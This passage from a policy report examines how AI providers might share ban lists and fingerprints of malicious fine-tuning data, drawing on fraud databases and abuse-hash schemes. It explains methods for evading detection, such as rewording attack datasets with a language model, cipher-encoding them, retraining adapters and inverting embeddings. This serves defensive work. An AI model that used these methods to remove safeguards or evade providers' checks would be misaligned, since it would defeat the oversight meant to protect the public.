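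But B now needs A's help with each guess, and A can count the requests. At the speed Angelou and colleagues measured, answering ten billion queries would take A's server about 13 days, compared with 25 seconds for guessing plain hashes offline. A limit on queries would prevent guessing on that scale, but it wouldn't stop a company from checking whether a rival had banned ten particular people.

Even if a system reveals only the number of matches, repeated queries can expose which entries matched. Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied a COVID-19 contact-tracing system that returned only such counts. By varying the list they submitted, they identified about 26 infected patients' codes in 135 runs. Angelou and colleagues recommend query limits and regular key changes for the count-only version. A count would also be of little use to a fine-tuning provider,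 which has to decide about a particular customer.

With more than two providers, a group could reveal only customers whom several of them had banned, which would protect people from a single provider's mistake. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) presents a protocol of this kind. A central computer has to try every combination of providers that could reach the threshold. Six providers and a threshold of two give 15 combinations, while twenty providers and a threshold of three give 1,140. Delay is a larger problem for a ban list. With a threshold of two, the second provider to ban a customer would get no warning, because the customer's name would appear only after that ban.

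### What fraud databases achieve

The National Fraud Database, run by Cifas for its nearly 800 member organisations, is the closest precedent with published figures. Members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025 and prevented £2.4 billion in losses, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). The savings figure is Cifas' own and doesn't show how much fraud members would have caught without the database.

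Identity fraud made up 54% of the 2025 cases. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports that the share rose to 59% in the first half of 2026, so many of the names in the database must belong to victims. Cifas requires members to mark innocent people separately, and both card networks have a reason code for identity theft. An AI ban list would also need a way to mark victims, because a customer who expects to be banned has good reason to pay with a stolen card.

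The precedent is weaker on evidence, because a bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent when the victim complains or the money disappears, while an AI provider may have only a training file and some test results. Cifas members also have many more cases to share. If AI providers catch only a few dozen customers a year fine-tuning models for crime, most searches of a ban list will find nothing.

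### Three ways to run a ban list

A central list is the simplest to use because one organisation collects the entries, applies the same rules to all of them and makes each correction once. The payment industry's MATCH list works this way. Payment firms must check every applicant against it and add qualifying merchants within one business day. But a mistaken entry spreads just as quickly, and Stripe says most payment processors reject listed businesses automatically. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service warns that a fraud listing can have severe consequences for an individual. If AI providers agreed to refuse everyone on such a list, they could also face claims of an unlawful boycott.

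In a query service, each provider keeps its own list and answers yes or no when another provider asks about a customer. With private set intersection (PSI), the provider answering doesn't learn which customer the query was about. Corrections take effect once the provider updates its list. A yes doesn't include the reason for the listing or the strength of the evidence, so the service should return a reason code with each match or tell the provider asking whom to call. Someone would also have to set query limits and check that members follow them. PSI finds only exact matches, so it can find the same card number on two lists but can't recognise a similar pattern of behaviour.

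Investigators can recognise such patterns if they talk to each other directly. They can explain that three accounts seem to belong to one person, say how sure they are and answer questions. These conversations are slow and favour large companies whose staff already know each other, which could leave out the smaller firms that fine-tune open-weight models. Cifas runs a separate intelligence service for information that doesn't meet the criteria for its databases, and its staff decide whether to pass each submission on. A similar intermediary could give small AI providers access to this kind of information without putting every suspicion on a list.

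Direct contact looks like the best place to start for fine-tuning, because there are probably few cases and the evidence usually needs explaining. A query service would make sense for cases an investigator has confirmed, especially if it covered company numbers and payment details, which are harder to replace. A central list with automatic rejection would need far more reliable detection than providers have now.

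## How hash-sharing schemes for abusive content work

Technology companies already share lists far larger than any list of banned fine-tuning customers would be. Most entries are hashes, which are codes for pictures and videos. The main schemes cover child sexual abuse, terrorist propaganda and intimate images published without consent. One of them, Lantern, also lists accounts.

### Child sexual abuse images

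US law requires companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, only 48% of the 29.4 million images companies submitted in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Because the same pictures recur so often, a list of known ones can catch a large share of what circulates.

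Before an image or video goes on the list, people have to confirm what it shows. NCMEC's analysts review each one at least three times. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assessors view every item and grade its severity, and a separate team checks their work. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, the charity assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025 and added 317,101 new ones to the list.

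The organisation then computes a hash. The schemes use both ordinary hashes, which match only identical files, and perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints for pictures and videos. A simple perceptual hash takes four steps to compute.

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 squares and remove the colour.
2. Work out the average brightness of the 64 squares.
3. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a code of 64 digits.
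4. To compare two pictures, count the positions where their codes differ.

Resizing or compressing a picture barely changes the brightness of the squares, so the copy's code might differ from the original's in two digits. An unrelated picture's code would typically differ in about 32. The platform sets a limit, say five, below which it treats two pictures as the same. A higher limit catches more heavily edited copies but also more innocent pictures. Mirroring or cropping moves the bright areas and can defeat this simple version. Deployed systems, such as PDQ for images and TMK for videos, are more elaborate, but they also measure how close two codes are.

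Companies can compare hashes only if they compute them in the same way, and for years Google and Meta used video hash formats that did not work with NCMEC's list. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* reports that NCMEC and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, fixed this by computing new hashes for more than 220,000 known videos in formats that the two companies could use. They could do this only because NCMEC still had the videos, since the new hashes could not be computed from the old ones.

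A platform that uses the list computes the hash of each upload and looks for a close match. US companies can choose whether to search for known images, but they must report any they find. In Britain, the regulator's codes require some services to use hash matching. In the EU, voluntary detection relied on a temporary exemption from privacy law, which ended in April 2026. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, the Council of the EU announced in July that the exemption would return until April 2028.

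NCMEC also paid for an outside check of its list. Moderators from Concentrix, a content-moderation company, twice reviewed each of the 538,922 unique images and videos then on it (Concentrix, 2024). They objected to 59, or about one in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the US legal definition, five were cartoons, two would not play, and two showed people who could have been adults. NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five business days. This is strong evidence that the listed files belong there, but the audit did not test how often a perceptual hash matches an innocent picture.

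### Terrorist content

Terrorist content is harder to define. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that four technology companies founded in 2017, limits its database to material its members broadly agree on. At first it accepted only pictures and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIL. In 2019 it began accepting footage that attackers film of their own violence, and later attackers' manifestos and web addresses that lead to listed material.

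A member that finds abusive content on its platform computes a hash, labels it and adds it to the database. Other members compare their uploads with the database, and each decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so no entry triggers automatic removal on another platform.

According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database contains about 2.4 million hashes but only 408,000 distinct items. Each item has about six hashes on average because each edited copy or hash format adds another. Almost 120,000 hashes are labeled as relating to a single attack in Udaipur, India, in 2022, after which the killers released a video. GIFCT's report from the previous year (2025) also counted 408,000 distinct items, so the roughly 123,500 hashes that members added in 2025 seem to be mostly new hashes for known material. Some could still be for new items if other items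 were removed.

Members can withdraw hashes they submitted, for instance because another member disagreed or because they no longer have the original. Privacy law limits how long a company may keep the content, and GIFCT stores none, so a hash can stay in the database after the content behind it has been deleted. Members can also record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback at the end of 2025. Most of it was favourable, but nobody knows whether members would agree with the other 98%.

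Membership is voluntary, and X, one of the founders, left in 2025. Anthropic and the code-hosting site GitHub joined that year, though GIFCT does not list either among the members connected to the database.

### Intimate images

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, doesn't use a verifier. Adults who fear that someone will publish an intimate picture of them select the picture on their own phone or computer, which computes the hash. Only the hash goes to the participating platforms. If a platform finds a match, it checks whether the picture breaks its rules and removes it if so.

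This protects the person's privacy, but nobody looks at a picture before its hash goes on the list. Someone could submit a harmless or newsworthy picture to suppress it, and only the platform's own review would prevent that.

The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that the number of protected images rose 97% in a year. NCMEC's Take It Down, a similar service for pictures of people under 18, received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025.

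Regulation is now pushing more platforms to take part. *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, recommends that certain services use hash matching with a database at least as good as StopNCII's. Services that use another method must be able to show that it works, according to SWGfL, which has an interest in their choosing StopNCII.

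### Lantern

Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, comes closest to the exchange that AI providers might want. Its members share "signals" of child sexual exploitation, which can be hashes, web addresses or account details. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 574,702 web addresses, 369,230 hashes and 32,729 keywords and AI prompts, but only 6,941 pieces of account information.

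Before uploading a signal, a company must review the case by hand and attach at least one tag from a shared vocabulary. Companies that receive the signal must investigate on their own platforms and may act only if they find a violation of their own rules. When the apparent offender is a child, the company shares the signal only with the platform directly concerned. AI providers could likewise share sensitive or uncertain cases only with the providers directly concerned.

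Sharing account details as well as hashes can help platforms find related accounts. In one case, Meta shared Discord usernames and web addresses connected to a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced girls into producing abuse material. Roblox used these details to find other accounts linked to a user it had previously banned for child exploitation content. Some of the signals also matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already closed. This is direct evidence that offenders use several services and return after a ban. Nobody has yet published such evidence about fine-tuning customers.

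The overall results are harder to interpret. Members reported action against 31,504 accounts in 2025 (another page of the same report gives 31,485), compared with 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The number of signals rose significantly over the same period. The Tech Coalition says companies report results voluntarily and are still changing how they count them. It also says members shared fewer account details than the year before and that some signals arrive after the recipient has dealt with the problem. The fall in accounts acted on may therefore reflect less useful signals, different counting or both.

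The table compares the schemes at the end of 2025, except for StopNCII, whose figure is from November.

| Scheme | Companies | Entries | Who adds | Who removes | What a match requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | 78 | 12.1 million hashes | NCMEC's analysts | NCMEC | US companies must report abuse material they become aware of |
| IWF | 54 | 3.2 million hashes | IWF's assessors | IWF | Depends on national law; members use matches to block uploads |
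| GIFCT | 39, not all connected | 2.4 million hashes | Members and GIFCT | The member that submitted the hash | Nothing; each member decides |
| StopNCII | Bluesky, F2F.com and others | 2 million images | The person in the picture | The same person | Removal if the picture breaks the platform's rules |
| Lantern | 31 | 983,602 signals shared in 2025 | Members, after manual review | Only the member that uploaded the signal | An investigation before any action |

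### Disputed entries and copied mistakes

Critics have long objected that companies cannot police terrorist content fairly without an agreed definition of it. According to an early article in Just Security, GIFCT's first transparency report did too little to ease concerns about freedom of expression. Others complained that a database built around one UN sanctions list concentrated on Islamist material and neglected white supremacist violence. GIFCT acknowledged that many of the people it consulted shared this view, and widened its criteria in response. The wider criteria address that bias but leave more to judgement. About three quarters of the behavioural labels in the database are now for "glorification" of terrorist acts, which is much more open to interpretation than whether a picture shows child abuse.

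A mistaken entry can also reach every member. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among companies and civil society groups, warns that wrongful removals more often affect Muslims, LGBTQ people and speakers of minority languages. It also warns that lists made for one purpose may come to serve others, and that users may get neither an explanation nor a way to appeal. One participant replied that refusing to use such lists would probably harm human rights more, especially children's.

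The schemes' main safeguard is that each company reviews matches for itself, which works only if it has the staff. The consultancy BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, written before Lantern's launch, warned that some smaller members might be unable to review every signal by hand. Some participants also told BSR that signals often lacked the context needed to verify them. A small company that receives a vague signal has to either ignore it or trust the sender, repeating any mistake the sender made.

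Outside audits could find such mistakes, but they are rare. Concentrix described its review of NCMEC's list as the first of any such list. BSR recommended that the Tech Coalition look into audits and access for researchers. GIFCT asked a terrorism research centre to review its database, and according to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, the review focused on the criteria for inclusion. BSR credits GIFCT's more detailed transparency reports with winning over some critics. Those reports count entries, but outsiders cannot use them to check whether a particular entry is correct.

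Large companies also have the most influence. Until recently Meta, Microsoft and YouTube made up GIFCT's whole operating board, and Lantern runs on a platform that Meta developed and provides for free. Both schemes are broadening. GIFCT's members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026, and the number of companies contributing signals to Lantern rose from eight to 15 in 2025. Still, about half of Lantern's members only receive signals. A fine-tuning scheme could easily develop the same way, with a few large providers writing the entries and the specialist firms that tune open-weight models relying on them.

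### Listing abusive AI models

None of the schemes lists AI models or adapters, though a shared list of models tuned to produce abuse images would be the closest precedent for sharing intelligence about malicious fine-tuning. Lantern's members shared 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All 5,641 were web addresses, and most led to "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The Tech Coalition planned a working group for AI companies in 2026.

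According to a 2026 paper from the Council of the European Union, offenders fine-tune open image models to get around their safeguards, and some of the resulting models are popular in offender communities. If people share a popular adapter as an unchanged file, a list of ordinary hashes would be enough to find copies on hosting sites. However, anyone could change the hash by slightly rounding the adapter's parameters, and perceptual hashes for pictures do not work on model parameters.

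Confirming an entry would also be difficult because, as Africa and colleagues noted, generating test images carries legal risk. An organisation with legal authority to handle the material would probably have to do the testing.

Existing image lists can help earlier, when someone uploads training data. IWF (2026) warns that people can fine-tune image models on photographs of real abuse. A provider that tunes image models could check each upload against the known photographs, and the IWF offers AI companies its list for screening user uploads (*Generative AI Model Providers*). According to the AI Incident Database, researchers used perceptual hashes in 2023 to look for abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of training images.

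Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about suspected abuse material in training data. None contained information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. A hash match in a customer's fine-tuning upload would be more useful, because the provider would have the customer's account details.

### What fine-tuning data lack

Hash-sharing works best for child abuse images partly because they are illegal almost everywhere. The IWF can grade a picture against an Interpol standard for material that is illegal in all 196 member countries, so companies have little to dispute. Most data for malicious fine-tuning is text, and much of it is probably lawful to own. A criminal and a researcher who tests safeguards could have identical files of dangerous questions with helpful answers.

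Offenders also want particular images and share them for decades, so one confirmed entry can produce matches for years. But a customer who wants a model without safeguards doesn't need any particular dataset and can have a language model reword every example. Exact copies of published attack datasets would still match, but detecting reworded copies would require a text fingerprint that stays the same when the wording changes.

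NCMEC and the IWF employ people whom companies trust to judge whether an image is abusive. No organisation does this for fine-tuning data, and reading a dataset would often not show whether it is harmful, because the harm also depends on the model being trained. GIFCT has managed without a central verifier by limiting itself to material on which its members broadly agree. AI providers could similarly start with exact copies of known attack datasets, but someone would have to keep the original files so that other providers could check the entries.

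## Fingerprinting and sharing attack datasets

A provider that rejects an attack dataset can help other providers recognise it by sharing fingerprints, which are codes they can compare with their own customers' uploads. It can also share the data, or an imitation of it, so that they can build and test detectors. Both approaches are still proposals for fine-tuning data, but the matching methods are well established because AI developers use them to remove duplicates from their own training data.

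### Hashing files and examples

A hash of a whole file matches only an identical file, so changing one character or reordering the examples prevents a match. Providers could remove some accidental differences by converting every file to lower case, single spaces and a fixed layout before hashing, but a customer could still deliberately avoid a match by deleting one line.

Hashing each example separately lets providers recognise a dataset after more changes than hashing the whole file would. For example, a provider might reject a file of 200 examples and share a hash of each. If the customer shuffles the file, replaces 50 examples and uploads it to a second provider, the other 150 hashes still match. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024) describes a cryptographic protocol that compares datasets entry by entry,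 in any order. The protocol is meant for organisations that want to train a model together without using the same text twice.

The first provider should list only the harmful examples in an attack dataset, so it has to find them. One dataset that Egler and colleagues tested contained 1% harmful examples, hidden in a harmless public collection. If a provider listed every line of that file, any honest customer who trained on the same collection would match most of the list.

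A full training example is much harder to guess from its hash than a phone number is. But an attacker who obtained the list of hashes could check which of his own examples providers already knew about, and rewrite only those. Private set intersection would make this harder, because he could no longer check his examples against the list offline.

Even per-example hashes miss most near-copies. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared exact matching with a method called MinHash on 13,197 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot. Exact matching caught 5.81% of the duplicates, and MinHash caught 31.32%.

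### Matching near-copies with MinHash

MinHash, which dates from 1997, estimates how much text two documents share. It first cuts each document into overlapping pieces, such as every run of three words. The Jaccard similarity, *s*, is the number of distinct pieces that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in either.

For example, the prompt "Write an email asking the customer to confirm their password today" has 11 words and therefore nine three-word pieces. If someone replaces "password" with "PIN", two pieces change. The two versions contain 11 different pieces in total and share seven of them, so *s* is 7/11, or about 0.64.

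Comparing every new example with every listed one would be slow, and it would require the text. MinHash uses short signatures instead.

1. Put all possible pieces in a random order, and note which of the text's own pieces comes first. In practice, software hashes every piece and keeps the smallest hash.
2. Repeat this with other random orders, say 100 in total. The 100 results are the text's signature.
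3. Divide the signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers each.
4. Treat two texts as a candidate match if all the numbers in at least one band agree.

The method works because two signatures agree at any given position with probability *s*. Every piece that occurs in either text is equally likely to come first in the random order. If the first piece occurs in both texts, both signatures record it. Otherwise, they record different pieces.

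The chance of a candidate match follows from that. All *r* numbers in a band agree with probability *s*ʳ, so a band fails with probability 1 − *s*ʳ. All *b* bands fail with probability (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ. The chance that at least one band agrees is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

Leskovec (2024), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, gives an example with 20 bands of five numbers. For a pair with similarity *s* = 0.8, the probability that a given band agrees is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The probability that none of the 20 bands agree is (1 − 0.8⁵)²⁰, or about 0.00035, so the method finds about 99.96% of such pairs.

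Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used much longer signatures, with 450 bands of 20 numbers, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. The table shows the formula's results for both settings.

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of a candidate match, 20 bands of 5 | Chance of a candidate match, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1.6% |
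| 0.7 | 97.5% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 99.5% |

The chance always rises along an S-shaped curve. According to the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items*, the curve is steepest at a similarity of roughly (1/*b*)^(1/*r*), which is 0.55 for the shorter signatures and 0.74 for the longer ones.

AI developers can use a loose setting on their own data because they can check each candidate match. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes exact copies, uses MinHash to find candidates, and then compares the candidates' wording directly. Its developers accept some false positives, which lose them only a few documents. A provider that receives codes from a competitor has no text to compare, and a customer could lose an account over a false positive. The provider would need a stricter setting, or someone at the competitor who can check the match.

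The method is less reliable on short examples. Changing one word in the middle of the 11-word prompt changes three pieces and lowers *s* to 0.5, where the 20-band setting misses the pair more than half the time. The same edit in a 200-word example leaves *s* at 0.97. Providers should therefore compute signatures from the prompt and the answer together.

Providers should also compute fingerprints for each example. If a customer hides 100 known harmful examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the whole file has a similarity of only about 0.01 to the original attack dataset, and MinHash would almost never flag it. Alternatively, providers could measure what share of a known example appears anywhere in the upload. *Beam* uses this method to keep test questions out of training data. It removes any document that contains at least 30% of a question's runs of 13 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

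A signature can expose short pieces of the text. With an ordinary public hash function, each number in the signature is the hash of one three-word piece. Ten thousand common words make a trillion three-word combinations, and at the speed Hagen and colleagues measured for phone numbers, one graphics card could try them all in about 42 minutes for each number. Providers could prevent this by combining each band into a single hash, because a guesser would then need to get five pieces right at once.

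These combined hashes also work with private set intersection, since the software again looks for exact matches. In *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection*, Adir, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) matched two sets of about a million records this way in 11 to 45 minutes, depending on the network. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) describes a system designed to give more accurate results for aid organisations looking for people who have registered with more than one of them. The system turns each record into a string of ones and zeros and privately checks how many digits differ between two strings, much as platforms compare perceptual hashes of pictures. It took three hours at its target size of about 100,000 records per organisation, and missed 0.6% of duplicates in synthetic data.

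However, Rausch and colleagues assumed that most differences between records were honest mistakes. They consider this kind of matching inappropriate where people can lie without detection, as attackers who upload training data can.

### Comparing meaning with embeddings

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. "Help me get into someone's email account" and "How could I read another person's inbox?" share no three-word sequence, but their embeddings would probably be close.

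Comparing embeddings helps detect reworded data. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a paper on a system that proves mathematical theorems, switched to embeddings to find duplicates in part of its training data because other methods missed lightly reworded problems. It treated pairs with a similarity above 0.75 as duplicates, a threshold chosen with a small test that weighed distinct problems wrongly removed against duplicates missed.

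*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the older methods miss. The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words or code. They then ran standard duplicate filters on the confirmed pairs. A filter that combined MinHash with matching runs of 13 words removed 0.09% of the pairs from one programming test and none from another. The best single filter removed 6.5%. These pairs differ more than ordinary paraphrases do, because the researchers also counted items that pose a more general version of the problem, so the filters would probably do somewhat better on a lightly edited attack dataset.

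Embeddings found those pairs but also produced many false matches. Even above a similarity of 0.8, only 60% to 85% of pairs were real duplicates. A provider that used embeddings to look for instructions on poisoning people would probably also flag some toxicology courses. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model read both texts in a sample of the matches, and it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Providers could use the same check, but one of them would have to show its text to whoever runs it.

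All the providers would also need to use the same embedding model, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. If they later changed models, someone would need the original text to compute new embeddings. NCMEC had the same problem with its video hashes.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding protects the text much less than a hash does. Early attacks recovered only an unordered set of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In 2023, researchers introduced vec2text, which recovers whole sentences. One model generates an initial guess at the text from the embedding. A second model repeatedly compares the guess's embedding with the target and revises the guess, until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

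Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested vec2text on current commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and up to five revisions of each reconstruction. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. With Mistral's model, the figures were 18.5% and 31.6%. Many of the other reconstructions were close in meaning to the original text. The attacker needs no access to the embedding model beyond sending it text. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards.

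The health-related figure may be high because many of those prompts start with the same few phrases. Elaasar and Lopes had much less success with code and did not test long texts, so their rates may not apply to a full training example with a long answer. Still, a recovery rate of one in four is far too high for a company to share embeddings of customer data as if they were anonymous.

Adding random noise to the embeddings is one common defence. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack that removes much of the noise and then reconstructs the text. On noisy embeddings, the attack scored about 154% higher than ordinary vec2text on a standard measure of word overlap. Noise strong enough to stop such an attack would probably also make the matching less accurate.

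Private matching protocols would let providers compare embeddings without handing them over, but according to Rausch and colleagues, the protocols for this kind of data scale poorly to long lists of numbers, and the OpenAI embeddings in the test have 1,536 numbers each. For now, a trusted intermediary that holds the embeddings and returns only matches seems more practical, provided that it protects them as carefully as the text itself.

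### Rewriting and encoding the data

A customer who expects these checks can defeat most of them by using a language model to rewrite the data. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) used one to create varied training examples for a detector, rewriting known attacks into three versions in each of seven styles while keeping each attack's goal. An attacker could give a model the same task. Exact hashes would match none of the rewrites. MinHash would find only those that kept much of the wording, and embeddings would find more but also produce false matches.

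Reworded data can be as effective as the original. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded reasoning puzzles, its score rose by about 20 percentage points, as much as with the original puzzles. On a programming test, exact copies helped more with questions the model had trained on, while reworded copies helped more with questions it had not seen. These experiments did not involve removing safeguards, but there is little reason to think an attack dataset depends on its exact wording.

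Encoded datasets are even harder to match. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduces the CIFR benchmark, which includes attacks that scramble the alphabet with a key. The same dataset encoded with a new key has almost no text in common with the old version, and an ordinary embedding model is unlikely to place the two close together. A provider that works out the encoding can decode the file and fingerprint the result. Other providers would therefore gain more from a description of the encoding than from hashes of the encoded file.

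Fingerprints would mainly catch people who don't change their data, such as someone who copies a published attack dataset or submits the same file to several providers. Nobody has published figures on how many people do this, but checking for matches takes few resources. A match is also better evidence than most other traces of a fine-tuning job, as long as the fingerprint list covers only examples with no ordinary use.

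### Hashes of adapters

LoRA adapters circulate as files, and Li and colleagues describe openly sharing them as common. One harmful adapter can therefore reach many people who never see its training data.

Thorn already shares a list of hashes of harmful image models. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that the list covers models verified as optimised to generate child sexual abuse material, for instance by fine-tuning on real abuse images. Invoke, an image-generation service, checks every model uploaded to its hosted service against the list. By April 2025, it had found no matches. Civitai, a large site for publishing image models, keeps its own list. It had removed 258 models and blocked 380 attempts to upload one. The companies reported these figures, and Thorn did not audit them.

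The difference probably has more to do with the two businesses than with the lists. People go to Civitai to publish and find models, so someone is likely to upload the same file again. A customer of a fine-tuning service often has no file, because the provider keeps the adapter on its own servers. A hash of the adapter would help only if the customer could download the adapter and then tried to load it at another provider or publish it.

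Two fine-tuning jobs with the same dataset and base model can produce adapters that behave alike but have unrelated hashes. LoRA training normally starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, and small rounding differences between machines add up. An attacker who still has the dataset can therefore evade a hash match by paying for another job. A provider that lists an adapter should also list any fingerprints it has of the training data.

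### Ways to share the data itself

Fingerprints can find only data that somebody has already listed. A detector can learn to recognise new data of the same kind, but its developers need examples to train and test it on. Researchers have released some publicly, such as CIFR, but they thought of the attacks in it themselves, and only providers know what real customers have tried.

A full copy of a caught dataset would be the most useful thing to send. The receiving provider could fine-tune its own model on the data to test whether the attack works there, and could compute fingerprints in any format it liked. But a leak would put a working attack in circulation, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. A provider could also hand a biology company's research to its competitors if it acted on a false alarm like the auditing agent's about protein data.

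The sender could at least make leaks easier to trace by putting different hidden markers in each recipient's copy. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tested whether such markers remain detectable in a model trained on the marked data. The AUROC was 0.90, and it fell only to 0.86 when the researchers paraphrased all the data first. However, the test recognised only about half of the models trained on marked data, so it might well miss a leak.

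Synthetic imitations protect the customer better. The first provider describes the technique, and a language model that was never given the original file generates new examples from the description, so the examples cannot leak customer data. They can still be dangerous, because examples that imitate the attack well enough to train a detector may also work as an attack. They may also lack details that the description left out, or share the style of the model that wrote them. A detector could then learn to recognise the style and miss the attack. The first provider can check for this by running the finished detector on the real dataset.

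A third arrangement is a secure environment, where staff from other providers can study the data and run programs on it but cannot download it. This works for detectors that use only the text, but not for probes that use a model's activations, because no company is likely to load its closed model onto a competitor's computers. A neutral host would make this a little easier, but someone would have to pay for it and check what leaves the system.

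Providers could also share detectors instead of data. The second provider would send its detector to the first, which would run it on the attack dataset and some harmless files and return only the scores. The second provider might learn that its detector caught 31 of 40 harmful examples, but it would not learn what the other nine looked like, and it would have to reveal its detector to a competitor.

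| Method | Usefulness | What could leak | Customer confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Highest: recipients can retrain, test and compute new fingerprints | A working attack, from any recipient | Poor, especially after a mistaken accusation |
| Synthetic imitation | Good if the technique description is accurate | A possibly working attack, without the original data | Good if the writer sees only the description |
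| Secure environment | Good for detectors that read text | Whatever visitors remember or manage to export | Moderate: competitors' staff can see the data |
| Sending the detector to the data | Good for testing, poor for learning why a detector fails | Details of the detector | Good: only scores leave |

A provider with enough data can also train a detector and let others use it. Google does this for child sexual abuse material. Portnoff and Simpson report that partners such as Snap and Adobe use its free tools to check billions of images and videos a month. Since October 2024, Google has also supported partners that cannot send it the images themselves. A text classifier for fine-tuning data could work the same way, although attackers might open accounts with participating providers to find out what it misses.

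For some material, the law rules out most of these options. Possessing or generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in Britain in all contexts, including safety testing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. New legislation is meant to let the government authorise a small number of organisations to test models under strict conditions. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, says the legislation will also cover checks for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Both sources describe a power to test models, and providers should not assume that it would let them share training images with one another. Synthetic substitutes for those images would also be illegal, so hashes from NCMEC or the IWF remain the safer route.

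For text, the best first step would be to share a description of the technique and a small set of synthetic examples. Recipients could build detectors from these and send the detectors back for testing on the real file. That would give them most of the benefit of having the file without copying a customer's data to every competitor. The sender could share full copies only when the synthetic examples prove inadequate and an investigator has confirmed the abuse.

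## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's six members have agreed to share information about risks from their most advanced models, and they could use this agreement to warn each other about malicious fine-tuning. The Forum's progress reports include no case of malicious fine-tuning, so whether the agreement covers it depends on how members interpret the text. The closest current example is adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, collected in violation of that company's terms of service.

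### From informal notices to an agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. One of its original tasks was to set up a secure way for companies to exchange safety information. The Forum started by sharing material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic described several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same with OpenAI's threat intelligence reports.

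The Forum then worked with members' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle the scope and legal protections of a formal agreement. All the members signed it, according to the Forum's March 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary.

The agreement deliberately covers only a short list of serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this brings together the teams who can fix them and spares those teams a lot of low-value reports. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, does not include the agreement itself, so outsiders have to rely on the Forum's summaries.

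### What members can share and how they can use it

The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, data poisoning and other attempts to bypass safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members can share information about potential threat actors, methods of attack and cyber-threat indicators.
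- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

Recipients can use the information for nine purposes. The last column gives examples of how each might apply to fine-tuning, but the Forum has not reported these uses.

| Permitted use | What it includes | Possible use against malicious fine-tuning |
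|---|---|---|
| Threat detection | Profiles of threat actors and signs of an attack | Recognise a banned customer's new account |
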